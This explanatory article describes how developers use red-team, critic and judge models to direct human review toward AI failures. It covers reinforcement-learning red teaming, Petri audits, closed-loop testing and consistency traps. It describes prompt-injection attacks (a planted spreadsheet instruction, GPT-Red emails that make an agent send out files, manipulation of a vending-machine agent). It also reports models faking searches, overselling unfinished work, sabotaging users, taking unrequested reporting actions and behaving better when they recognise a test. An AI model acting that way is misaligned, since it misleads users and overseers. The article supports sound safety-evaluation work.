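# Using one AI model to find another's failures for human review

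## Why human review has to be aimed, and how a second model can aim it

Companies that build AI models often use one model to look for another's failures. The models are mostly large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and then write answers, computer code or plans of action on request. A failure is an output that is false, harmful or plainly not what the user or the developer wanted. People still decide whether an output is a failure, but nobody can read everything a widely used model writes, so the second model directs them to the outputs that most need review. Some developers have it write difficult inputs before a release, and others have it point out faults in existing answers. These methods resemble two older practices: red teaming in computer security, in which a team attacks its own organisation's systems to find weak points, and code review in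 software engineering, in which a colleague reads each change before it goes into use.

### Volume, difficulty and rarity

Code review offers good data on volume because software companies log every change and every review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes per developer at the company rose by 51% in a year and lines per change roughly doubled. AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, accounted for more than four fifths of the rise in changes. Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands waiting. The gap between what is checked and what is produced is even wider for chat assistants. A typical test set holds hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*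 (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025).

Reviewers may also not fully understand the outputs they open. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, of whom only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review, so it has an interest in the result. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more. They found that AI-written code had made reviewing more burdensome, which can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. The number of outputs a tired reviewer opens can therefore overstate how many were properly checked.

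Some failures are also rare. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, looked for exchanges that could distort a user's picture of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. Severe cases made up 0.076% of the total, or 76 in 100,000. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, found that GPT-5.4 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search about 35 times in 100,000 turns of conversation. Other failures are much more common. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe overselling, such as declaring unfinished work done, in 1.8% of coding sessions. Models did the counting for all three rates, so any mistakes they made affect the figures.

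A round-number example, to which later sections return, shows what rarity does to review. A model has produced 100,000 outputs, of which 100 are failures, and people have time to check 1,000. That number is the *review budget*. If they pick the 1,000 at random, they can expect to meet

1,000 × (100 / 100,000) = 1 failure.

Each failure has a 1% chance of landing in the sample, so the chance that the sample misses all 100 is about 0.99 to the power of 100, or 37%. People would have to read 50,000 outputs to find half the failures on average. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment close to these conditions, with a budget of 1,024 labelled outputs and failure rates as low as a few in 100,000. Direct sampling with the same budget found no failures for most of the targets.

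Aiming can improve on this only because failures are unevenly spread. In the Claude study, about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed a moderate or severe potential for distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. Jones and colleagues likewise find that much of the risk often comes from the few queries most likely to produce the bad behaviour. Reviewers could exploit some of this unevenness by sorting on topic alone, but a model can also read every output. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that by October 2025 OpenAI's automatic code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside code changes a day.

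However, having a second model read everything does not automatically reduce people's workload. Newman and colleagues found no correlation between using AI for review and having less trouble keeping up. That result comes from one company, and teams with the worst backlogs may be the most likely to adopt AI review, which would hide a benefit. Still, it is a reason to ask exactly what the second model does for its users.

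### One round of the cycle

The *primary model* is the model whose outputs people want to check. A *red-team model* writes inputs meant to make the primary model fail. A *critic* reads a question and the primary model's answer and states what is wrong with the answer. OpenAI's CriticGPT, from 2024, is an early example. A *judge* scores an output or labels it as a failure or not. Red-team models, critics and judges are all *checking models*, and developers can use one model in several of these roles by giving it different instructions.

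*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a case in which a user asked ChatGPT for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data. The request didn't specify whether to clear some cells or remove whole rows. ChatGPT wrote a macro that removed whole rows without making a backup, and the user lost the data. Suppose a developer wants to find failures like this before users do.

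The red-team model starts by writing, say, 200 requests for macros, each vague in a different way about what to delete. These are *edge cases*, valid but unusual inputs near the limit of what the primary model handles correctly. The red-team model can also write *logical traps*, questions designed to make wrong answers detectable. For example, it could ask how many rows a given macro deletes from a sheet and, in a separate conversation, how many rows remain. If the two numbers don't add up to the sheet's original number of rows, at least one answer is wrong, and the developer can see this without knowing the correct answer to either question.

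The primary model then answers all 200 requests. The critic reads each request with its answer and writes down any fault it finds, such as a macro that removes entire rows when the request named only three columns. Each claim of a fault in a particular output is a *flag*. The judge scores the flagged answers (Sheahan's judges rate severity from 0 to 7), and the system ranks them. A person opens the answers at the top of the list, runs each macro on a copy of a spreadsheet and decides whether the fault is real. If it is, the output is a *confirmed failure*; if not, the flag was a false alarm.

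Failures that reviewers confirm can become training examples or permanent tests for the primary model, and they also show the red-team model where to probe next. False alarms help the developer correct the critic or the judge. The process then repeats, and parts of it already run without people, as in Anthropic's open-source testing tool Petri.

### Inventing inputs and sorting outputs

A developer can also start this cycle halfway through, by having a critic or judge sort outputs that real use has already produced. The same models can invent new inputs, so the two jobs are easy to confuse, but their results mean different things.

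Testing the primary model on invented inputs before a release shows what it *can* do wrong. The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of test inputs that make the primary model fail. If 40 of the 200 macro requests end in lost data, the attack success rate is 20%. The red-team model wrote those requests to cause trouble, so the rate doesn't imply that a fifth of users will lose data. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) adds that the rate can change from one session to the next, and that using it to compare applications is misleading unless the test inputs suit each of them.

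Sorting finds failures within a fixed set of conversations. In the Claude study, a small model screened out conversations irrelevant to the question, and a larger one rated the severity of the rest. Sorting can't find failures the set doesn't contain, and even a large set may miss rare ones. Williams and colleagues had an unreleased model write the next reply to the openings of real ChatGPT conversations, which let them estimate before release how often known kinds of misbehaviour would occur. They acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to turn up among 1 million. Finding such a failure in advance requires inputs that make it more likely.

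### Counting right and wrong flags

In the running example, the checking model sorts outputs into flagged and unflagged, so four counts can describe its successes and errors. Suppose it reads all 100,000 outputs, flags 500, and is right about 50 of those.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| No failure | 450 | 99,450 | 99,900 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

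*Precision* is the share of flags that are real failures, here 50 / 500, or 10%. *Recall* is the share of all real failures that the checking model flags, here 50 / 100, or 50%. Accuracy, the share of outputs classified correctly, would be a useless measure because a model that never flagged anything would score 99.9%, higher than this checking model's 99.5%.

Recall alone can mislead as well. Adams and colleagues describe a risk score at Meta that picks out the code changes most likely to cause an incident in live systems, and give the example of flagging 10% of changes to catch 60% of the harmful ones. In the running example, the same rates would produce 10,000 flags, 60 of them failures. Recall is higher than in the table, but precision is 0.6%, and there are ten times as many flags as the review budget allows. Reviewers who took 1,000 of them at random would see about six failures. With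 the 500 flags in the table, they would see 50 and still have half their budget left.

### What to read first

When there are more flags than reviewers can check, someone has to rank them by risk, not just by probability of failure. Srivastava and colleagues define risk by likelihood and severity together. In that sense, "high-risk" here means the probability that an output is a failure multiplied by how bad the failure would be.

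Ranking failures by probability can give a different order from ranking them by risk, which is probability times severity. One of the lesser failures in Sheahan's collection is an assistant that ended nearly every message with the same needless question. Suppose a judge is 90% sure of that failure and gives it a severity of 1, but is only 30% sure that a certain macro will wipe out data, with a severity of 6. The needless question ranks first by probability, but the macro ranks first by risk, at 1.8 to 0.9.

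In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) multiply the probability and severity of an error by how readily a reviewer could correct it, then divide by the cost of the review. They tested this rule on 720 answers, half of them deliberately wrong, with a budget of 144 reviews. Ranking by probability alone caught almost as many wrong answers as their rule, but the available evidence was enough to correct only about 43 of them, compared with about 102 under their rule. Their rule also left more of the severe errors unreviewed, because most of those in this test were hard to correct. The experiment used fixed rules in place of human reviewers and assigned every answer the same review cost. It therefore shows that the order of review matters, but it says much less about which order would serve real reviewers best.

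### The argument in five premises

The case for using a second model to aim human review rests on five claims.

1. The checking model finds real failures. This would be false if it had the same blind spots as the primary model and passed over the failures that matter.
2. Reviewers would have missed some of these failures, where a *missed failure* is a real one that the same reviewers, given the same time and no help from a model, would not have reported. This would be false if unaided reviewers reported the same failures in the same hours.
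3. Enough flags are real to be worth reading. This would be false if false alarms cost reviewers more than the confirmed failures were worth.
4. Reviewers judge flagged cases well. This would be false if they accepted wrong flags because the criticism sounded convincing, or dismissed right ones.
5. The unread remainder is safe enough to leave. This would be false if the outputs that nobody read still held failures too numerous or too severe to tolerate.

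The running example makes the second premise look easier to meet than it is, because it compares the checking model only with random reading. If reviewers recognise four in five of the 50 real failures among the flags, they confirm 40, against an expected one from random reading. The checking model has to beat experienced reviewers working from user complaints, who would do better than chance.

The fifth premise does not follow from the other four. Even if reviewers judge all 500 flags perfectly, the other 99,500 outputs still contain 50 failures, a rate of about 0.05%, which is half the original rate. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could come to treat a clean automated review as a guarantee of safety. Meta allows low-risk changes to go into use without a person reading them first, and more than 331,000 changes had gone through this automated route when Adams and colleagues wrote.

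## How a model generates edge cases and logical traps

Whether a checking model finds real failures before a release depends on the inputs the red-team model writes. Ordinary requests mostly get acceptable answers, so the red-team model has to write unusual ones that are likely to expose a fault. Researchers have tried several methods since 2022, which differ mainly in how much the red-team model learns from its earlier attempts.

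### Four kinds of difficult input

An edge case might be a request for a macro that deletes every empty row from a sheet where some rows look empty but contain a single space. Either reading of "empty" is reasonable, and the user isn't trying to trick the model.

An *adversarial input* comes from someone who wants the model to fail. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a spreadsheet, and a stranger has left an instruction in one cell telling any AI model to write like a pirate. This is a *prompt injection*, text that a third party inserts to override the user's request. A pirate-style summary is harmless, but the same kind of attack can make a model send private files to an outsider.

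A logical trap can consist entirely of easy questions, like the earlier pair about how many rows a macro deletes and how many remain. A developer learns little when a model fails a question that is merely hard, such as finding the shortest route through 200 towns, because everyone already knew the problem was difficult.

Some tests share features of both edge cases and adversarial attacks. Anthropic placed models as agents inside fictional organisations, gave them routine office tasks and hid evidence of wrongdoing among their files. In some versions the "wrongdoing" was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy, and models sometimes tried to report it anyway. This is an edge case because the files contain nothing malicious, but the researchers also built the scenario to tempt the model, as an attacker would. The distinction matters when people rank failures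 by risk, because an edge case can affect any user who encounters it, while an adversarial failure usually needs an attacker.

### From prompting to reinforcement learning

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues showed that a model could write such inputs in bulk. Their primary model was a chatbot built on DeepMind's language model Gopher, and the red-team model was Gopher itself. As the judge, they trained a smaller version of Gopher to estimate the probability that a reply was offensive. They compared four ways of producing questions.

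The simplest method in "Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models" was prompting. The researchers gave Gopher the opening of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and let it continue the list, repeating this until they had half a million different questions. A classifier labelled 3.7% of the chatbot's replies as offensive, or 18,444 replies. Finding a prompt for a new kind of behaviour typically took a few minutes.

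The next method put five earlier questions into the prompt as examples, favoring those that had worked. The researchers chose each with a probability proportional to e^(10r), where r is the judge's estimated probability that the reply was offensive. A question with r = 0.9 was about 3,000 times as likely to become an example as one with r = 0.1. This method drew offensive replies more often and kept the questions about as varied. A third method, *supervised learning*, trained Gopher further on the successful questions so that it would write similar ones. It drew offensive replies about as often as the second method, but its questions were less varied.

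The fourth method was *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries out different outputs, receives a numerical reward for each and gradually changes to make high-reward outputs more likely. The reward for a question was

−ln(1 − r),

which is 0.69 when the judge puts the probability of an offensive reply at 50%, 2.3 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%. The red-team model thus kept earning more as the judge became more certain. An output without a question mark received −3.

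With this reward alone, the red-team model could settle on one question that always works. Perez and colleagues therefore added a penalty for drifting away from the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty used the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For each possible next word, it takes the probability p under the trained model and q under the starting model, and adds up p × ln(p/q). Suppose the starting model would use a certain word in 1% of its questions and the trained model uses it in 78%. That change alone makes the divergence between their questions at least

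0.78 × ln(0.78/0.01) + 0.22 × ln(0.22/0.99) ≈ 3.1.

Training then minimised a weighted sum of this penalty and the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss, with the penalty weighted between 0.3 and 0.4.

At a weight of 0.3, more than 40% of the questions drew an offensive reply, about eleven times the rate for prompting alone. But 78% of those questions contained the word "invisible", because the red-team model had learned to ask what someone would do if they were invisible. At 0.4, the questions were about as difficult and as varied as a set that paid people had written for the same purpose. However, 36% of the human-written questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% for reinforcement learning and 2.3% for prompting.

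These results are for a 2022 chatbot, and they count flags, not confirmed failures. Perez and colleagues advise that if a judge raises many false alarms, developers should use it only to pick out candidates for a further check. Later methods still build on two of the paper's findings. First, a red-team model can write ordinary sentences that a user might plausibly type, whereas many earlier automated attacks altered single characters or produced gibberish. Second, the more often the model's attacks succeed, the less varied they tend to be.

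### Rewarding variety

Lack of variety is a particular problem when people have to read the results. If 78 of 100 flags come from the same trick, reviewers spend most of their time confirming one failure. OpenAI has described how automated red teamers tend either to repeat known attack strategies or to produce novel attacks that don't work. Reinforcement learning favours repetition because the hundredth copy of a successful attack gets the same reward as the first.

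*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) splits the task in two. First, a language model produces a long list of goals, each with its own test of success, either by brainstorming or by rewriting an existing collection of attacks. If the goal is to make the primary model urge the user to exercise daily, the judge checks whether the reply does so. The red-team model then learns to write attacks. Because it works on a different goal each time, the same trick should no longer pass every test.

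The red-team model also makes several attempts at the same goal, and it earns more for attempts that differ from the earlier ones. To measure the difference, the researchers convert each attack into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. The basic diversity reward is

1 − (similarity to the most similar earlier attempt).

Two attacks on different topics can use the same trick, such as asking for a satirical article. The full method therefore removes the part of each embedding that reflects the attack's goal and compares what is left, which mostly reflects style.

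Finally, the total reward is the product of the rewards for success, variety, brevity and similarity to the example attack supplied with each goal. A low score on any one of them therefore sharply reduces the total. An attack that succeeds with certainty but scores only 0.1 for variety earns 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, while one that scores 0.6 on both earns 0.36. If the rewards were added, the totals would be 1.1 and 1.2, and the red-team model would have little reason to try something new.

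Beutel and colleagues tested how well several versions could get GPT-4 Turbo to produce unsafe text. The table shows averages over ten attempts per goal. A diversity score of 0 means the attacks are all alike.

| Method | Success rate | Diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with one example | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| With a goal and example for each attack | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
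| Also rewarding difference from earlier attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Rewarding difference in style only | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The last version succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 96% for plain reinforcement learning, but its output was about seven times as diverse overall and nearly ten times as diverse in style. It is probably the better version for reviewers, because a varied set of failures is more useful to them than a larger set of near-copies.

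The scores somewhat overstate the method's success. An attack could earn part of its reward for any unsafe text, and the red-team model's attacks mostly earned only that part. Only 3% of the attacks from the two versions that rewarded difference achieved the specific goal they had started from. The diversity scores also don't always match a reader's impression. An older method that also rewarded novelty scored 0.08, four times the figure for plain reinforcement learning, but its attacks looked fairly uniform to the researchers. They also point to a deeper problem, which is that a judge supplies the reward, so the red-team model can earn it by finding inputs that mislead the judge instead of inputs that make the primary model fail.

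### Training attackers and defenders together

A red-team model that trains against a fixed primary model learns the weaknesses of that one version. Once the developer corrects them, the red-team model's attacks stop working. *Self-play* avoids this by training the attacker and defender at the same time, so each improvement in one makes the task harder for the other. Chess and Go programs have learned similarly, by playing against themselves.

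OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) describes a red-team model that learned to write prompt injections through self-play against a varied group of defending models. Each scenario specifies what GPT-Red controls, such as a banner on a web page or the body of an email, and what counts as a successful attack. In a simple case, a defender has to summarise a user's inbox, GPT-Red writes one of the emails, and the attack succeeds if the defender sends a file to an outside address. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack succeeds, and the defender earns one if it resists the attack and finishes the summary. If the defender didn't have to finish the summary, it could earn its reward by refusing to open any email, which would make it useless.

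OpenAI spent about as much computing power on this as on some of its largest runs of post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. By the end, GPT-Red could break nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. An early version of GPT-Red had discovered a new class of attack, in which the planted text imitates the primary model's own reasoning. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of all GPT-Red's direct prompt injections.

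Because GPT-5.6 learned from GPT-Red's attacks, that last figure mainly shows that GPT-5.6 resists this attacker, and a different one might do better. GPT-Red's results in new settings are better evidence that its skill extends beyond its training. It beat human red teamers on scenarios it had not trained on, and it attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order.

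Defining success in advance makes flags easier to review, because records show whether a file left the system or a price changed, which leaves reviewers little to dispute. But it also limits GPT-Red to failures that somebody has already specified. It wouldn't have found the macro that deleted whole rows, because nobody was attacking in that case and the harm came from a plausible reading of a vague request.

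### Auditors that build a scenario and try again

Some failures appear only after a long conversation or when the model has tools to misuse. The testing tool Petri uses a red-team model as an *auditor* that builds a whole situation around the primary model. A person first writes a *seed instruction*, a short description of something to investigate. One built-in seed is about whether the primary model flatters a user in a manic episode. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the documentation for the current version, the auditor invents the user, writes the background instructions and then holds a conversation of up to 30 turns. It can also make up tools for the primary model and write their results, so the primary model sends no real emails and deletes no real files.

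If the primary model resists, the auditor can roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try something else. This makes the search much more productive, but it also changes what a failure means. Suppose the primary model gives way in one out of ten attempts at a certain point in a conversation. Ten independent attempts from that point will produce at least one failure with probability

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

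A transcript that ends in failure is therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary users, who cannot rewind the conversation, would see the same failure.

When the conversation ends, a judge scores the transcript. The current version has 38 built-in scales, most for undesirable behaviour such as flattery, and each score has a written justification that cites particular messages. People can then sort the transcripts by score and read the worst first, which matters because there are so many. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditors each tested every primary model with 181 seed instructions. This produced 362 transcripts per model, and three judges then gave each model a total of 1,086 scores.

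The first release, in October 2025, came with a pilot of 111 seed instructions and 14 models. Anthropic reports that the auditor drew out deception, cooperation with human misuse and attempts to undermine oversight, among other behaviours. In the office scenarios, the researchers removed one feature at a time to see what made models report wrongdoing. Models reported it less often when their instructions gave them less freedom to act, when the organisation's leaders were not involved, and when the wrongdoing was less serious. Once a reviewer has confirmed a failure in an invented scenario, the developer can change one detail and run the scenario again, which a collection of real conversations does not allow.

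Anthropic acknowledged that 111 scenarios were too few to explore many possible edge cases, and version 2.0 added 70 more. People still play a large part in writing the scenarios. The developers brainstorm possible behaviours, write rough seed instructions and try them on a few models. Some are older models that misbehave more readily, which helps show whether a scenario can produce the behaviour at all. The developers then read the transcripts and correct the instructions wherever the auditor did something implausible.

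Realism matters partly because models sometimes recognise a test and behave better than usual. But making a scenario more realistic can also weaken the test. To make the scenarios more believable, Anthropic placed the temptations later in the conversation and surrounded them with everyday material. Several models then took fewer unrequested actions. Some appeared from the transcripts to have overlooked the temptation, so a lower score after such a change doesn't necessarily mean the model is safer.

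Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5 and has now handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds tools for evaluating AI. One experiment indicates why people are still part of the process. Anthropic planted three models that would deliberately sabotage their users' work. Its automated auditor exposed only one, and a person caught the other two by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

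### Choosing the next test from the last result

Petri runs its seed instructions in parallel, so a failure in one scenario doesn't affect which scenario comes next. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a *closed loop*. Its system keeps a record of 12 kinds of risk, such as invented facts, excessive refusal and agents that give themselves more authority than a task requires. In each round, the system selects one risk, has a red-team model write a test for it, runs the test on the primary model and passes the result to a judge. The judge's verdict goes into the record and influences which risk the system selects next.

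The selection has to balance two aims. Going back to a known weakness is likely to produce more failures, but a kind of risk with few tests behind it may hide something worse. Zhang and colleagues handle this with *Thompson sampling*, a standard method for such problems. For each kind of risk, with n tests and f failures so far, the system draws a random number from the distribution

Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1)

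and then tests the kind with the highest draw. The distribution describes which failure rates are plausible given the results so far. After ten tests and five failures, the draws average 0.5 and rarely stray far from it. After ten tests and no failures they average 1/12, or about 0.08, so this kind seldom wins. With no tests at all, every number between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The system will therefore often try an unexplored kind of risk, but it will drop it again if the tests keep coming back clean.

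Another rule stops the red-team model from rewriting the same successful test. The model sees short descriptions of recent and high-scoring tests and must change something substantial, such as the language, the user's role or the type of document. In one run of 99 rounds, the first 12 covered each risk category once and found no failures. The first failure appeared in round 13, in a category for errors that grow as later reasoning builds on them. Of the 87 rounds after the first 12, 58 went to the two weakest categories.

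Zhang and colleagues compared the loop with *static replay*, which sends existing test cases to the primary model unchanged. The loop found a higher rate of failures for every primary model that had a baseline, and the gap was widest for agents with tools, where replay found almost nothing. The comparison doesn't show that learning from results caused the gain, because the loop also has a capable model rewrite each case, and rewriting alone might account for much of it. An experiment that rewrote the cases but chose them at random would separate the two effects. The researchers say that their results don't isolate the contribution of each component.

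Their most useful experiment tested which models should write the tests and which should judge. They kept Kimi K2.6 as the primary model and tried seven models as test writer and the same seven as judge, in all 49 combinations. The choice of test writer accounted for 73.9% of the variation in failure rates, the choice of judge for only 5.6%, and the pairing of the two for the remaining 20.5%. GPT-5.5 was by far the most productive test writer, with an average failure rate of 57.8%, compared with 25.8% for the next best. As a judge it was unremarkable, with an average of 28.5%, compared with 28.1% for Kimi K2.6 and 28.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

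Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model that writes effective tests isn't necessarily a reliable judge. Their advice to choose the two separately seems sound, but the 49 combinations can't show which judge is best. A high failure rate may mean that a judge detects more failures or that it raises more false alarms, and there were no human verdicts to distinguish the two. The average also hides how much the choice of judge can matter. With GPT-5.5 writing the tests, the failure rate was 27.7% when Claude Opus 4.8 judged and 77.0% when Gemini did. Running more tests did not close the gap, as each rate had largely settled by the last few dozen of 285 cases. Part of the gap arises because the judge's verdicts guide the search, so different judges see different tests.

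### Traps that need no answer key

All the methods described so far need a judge, or a rule, that can recognise a failure in a single output. That is hard when nobody knows the right answer, as with a forecast, or when checking it would take an expert many hours. A logical trap avoids this problem by comparing outputs with each other.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the general form of a *consistency check*, which pairs a relation P between questions with a relation Q between answers. Whenever the questions satisfy P, the correct answers must satisfy Q, so if a model's answers violate Q, at least one of them is wrong.

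Suppose a red-team model asks for the probability that a new bridge will open by June and, in a separate conversation, for the probability that it won't. The primary model answers 70% to the first question and 50% to the second. The bridge either will or won't open by June, so the two numbers should add up to 100%, and they add up to 120%. Let p be the correct probability that it will. The first answer is then wrong by |0.7 − p|. The correct answer to the second question is 1 − p, so the second answer is wrong by |0.5 − (1 − p)|, which equals |p − 0.5|. Whatever p is,

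|0.7 − p| + |p − 0.5| ≥ 0.2,

because the distances from p to 0.7 and to 0.5 can't add up to less than the distance between those two numbers. At least one answer is therefore wrong by 10 percentage points or more, although nobody knows whether the bridge will open. The trap doesn't reveal which answer is at fault. If p is 0.7, only the second is wrong; if p is 0.5, only the first; and if p is 0.1, both are badly wrong.

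The same contradiction would cost a gambler money. Someone who believed both numbers would pay 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the bridge opens by June and 50 cents for one worth a dollar if it doesn't. They would spend $1.20 and get back exactly $1 either way. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turn this idea into a score, the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the model under a standard set of market rules. For an answer a to a question and b to its negation, the score is

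−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

The score is zero when a and b add up to 1. Answers of 50% and 60% score about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues use as the threshold for a violation. The bridge answers score about 0.043. A gap of the same size from 100% scores higher when the answers are near certainty. Answers of 89% and 1% add up to 10 points less than 100%, and 50% and 60% add up to 10 points more, but 89% and 1% score about 0.057.

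Negation is one of ten checks in that study. Others test whether two wordings of the same question get the same answer, whether an event is rated no more probable than another event it implies, and whether the probability of A, multiplied by the probability of B given A, equals the probability of both. A language model can write the linked questions at little cost. In the study, GPT-4o wrote negations, paraphrases and combinations of questions from forecasting websites and news articles. A further call to a model then discarded sets whose questions weren't related as intended. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model of the time, exceeded the threshold on 58% of the negation pairs from forecasting sites and 52% of those from news articles.

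Traps work for decisions as well as for probabilities. Fluri and colleagues had GPT-3.5 decide whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then changed the suspects' criminal records and asked again. In 78 cases, the model refused bail with the original record but not with a worse one. They also tested Leela, a chess program that plays better than any human. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling doesn't affect who is winning, but it changed Leela's evaluation by more than a quarter of the full scale in about one in 1,000 positions.

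Such contradictions are so rare in strong systems that random questions are an inefficient way to find them. For the chess experiment, Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters the positions with the largest contradictions so far. With a stronger setting of Leela, it found up to nine times as many serious contradictions as random sampling, but fewer small ones, because it selected for large ones. The closed loop and the logical trap therefore work well together, because the trap tests for failure without relying on a judge's opinion and the search makes failures frequent enough to find.

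Newer models still fall into logical traps, though less often into simple ones. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most of the models tested did very well on two basic checks, which compared the probabilities they gave to different outcomes of the same event. Models find it harder to stay consistent across separate questions. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 write related questions for a forecasting system built on GPT-5.1, which answered each one independently. On pairs made up of a question and its negation, where the two probabilities should add up to 100%, the average squared error was 0.047, about what a pair adding up to 122% would produce.

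### Faulty traps and consistent errors

A contradiction proves an error only if the questions are related in the way the trap assumes. In the macro example, the primary model might include the header row when it counts the rows that remain but not when it counts the rows the macro deletes. The numbers then won't add up, but both answers may be defensible. Fluri and colleagues checked their paraphrases by hand and still warned that some might describe slightly different events. A person who reviews a contradiction therefore has to read the questions before deciding which answer is wrong.

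The more serious limit is that consistent answers can still be wrong. If the primary model gives the bridge a 70% chance of opening by June and a 30% chance of not opening, it passes the negation check even if the builders have already abandoned the project. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes several of the checks without knowing anything about the world. Passing many different checks at once is harder, and in their data some checks did track accuracy. Across the forecasters they tested, violations of the rule for conditional probabilities correlated at 0.92 with forecasting error on questions from forecasting sites. For the negation check on news questions, the correlation was −0.36, so the forecasters that contradicted themselves more tended to be slightly more accurate.

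The connection between consistency and accuracy weakens further when someone trains or instructs a model to pass consistency checks. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Large violations on negation pairs fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but on paraphrases they rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Yuan and colleagues tried several ways of correcting their forecaster. In one, a language model without special training revised each group of related forecasts, which removed every violation they measured but made the forecasts about 4% less accurate. Their own method trained a model to read the reasoning behind each forecast as well as the numbers. It removed most of the violations and improved accuracy by about 9%, but the accuracy gain shrank to less than 3% when they withheld the reasoning.

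The macro is a small example of the same limit. Suppose the sheet has 100 rows, and the primary model's answer is that the macro deletes 30 and leaves 70. Those numbers add up, so the trap doesn't expose an error. If the macro actually deletes 40, someone has to run it or read the code to find out.

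## How a model criticises an answer already given

A critic model can read an answer for errors, so that a person can check one claim instead of the whole answer. Training a model to do this well is hard, mainly because people can't easily tell a correct critique from one that only sounds correct.

### The critique task

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), the critic is given a question Q and an answer A, and writes a critique C that states a fault in the answer. For the macro that removed whole rows, Q is the user's request, A is the macro, and C might be "The request named three columns, but line 4 deletes the entire row."

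A judge that gives the macro a severity of 6 has read the same request and code as the critic, but a reviewer can't tell from the number where to look. If a model corrects the macro instead, the reviewer has to compare the two versions to see what was wrong. A red-team model supplies only a new request, so someone else has to check whether the answer is any good.

Reviewers need to know where a fault is as well as what it is. *FLAWS* (2025), a test of whether models can find errors in scientific papers, points out that general reviews and scores may not show where the errors are, leaving human reviewers little to act on.

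### When a stated fault is easier to check than to find

A reviewer has to rule out every serious fault before approving an answer, but needs only one real fault to reject it. A critique therefore replaces an open-ended search with the question of whether the fault it names is real. One of Saunders and colleagues' test tasks is a logic puzzle with nine true-or-false variables and a long list of conditions. One condition is met if g is false, f is true or a is true. If a model's solution makes g true and both f and a false, a critic only has to name that condition, and anyone can confirm the fault by checking three values.

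The same can happen with real software. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a one-line change that looked routine but would have stopped a service from authenticating its users. The fault was "easy to read past in the diff but obvious once pointed out" (a diff shows what a change adds and removes). This advantage applies only to faults that the critic states, so if it finds nothing, the reviewer is no closer to knowing that the answer is sound.

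Some of the faults a critic reports take nearly as much work to check as to find. Suppose a critic writes that nothing verifies a user's permission before a certain function deletes a file. If forty other source files call that function, the permission check could be in any of them, so the reviewer has to read all forty to confirm the claim.

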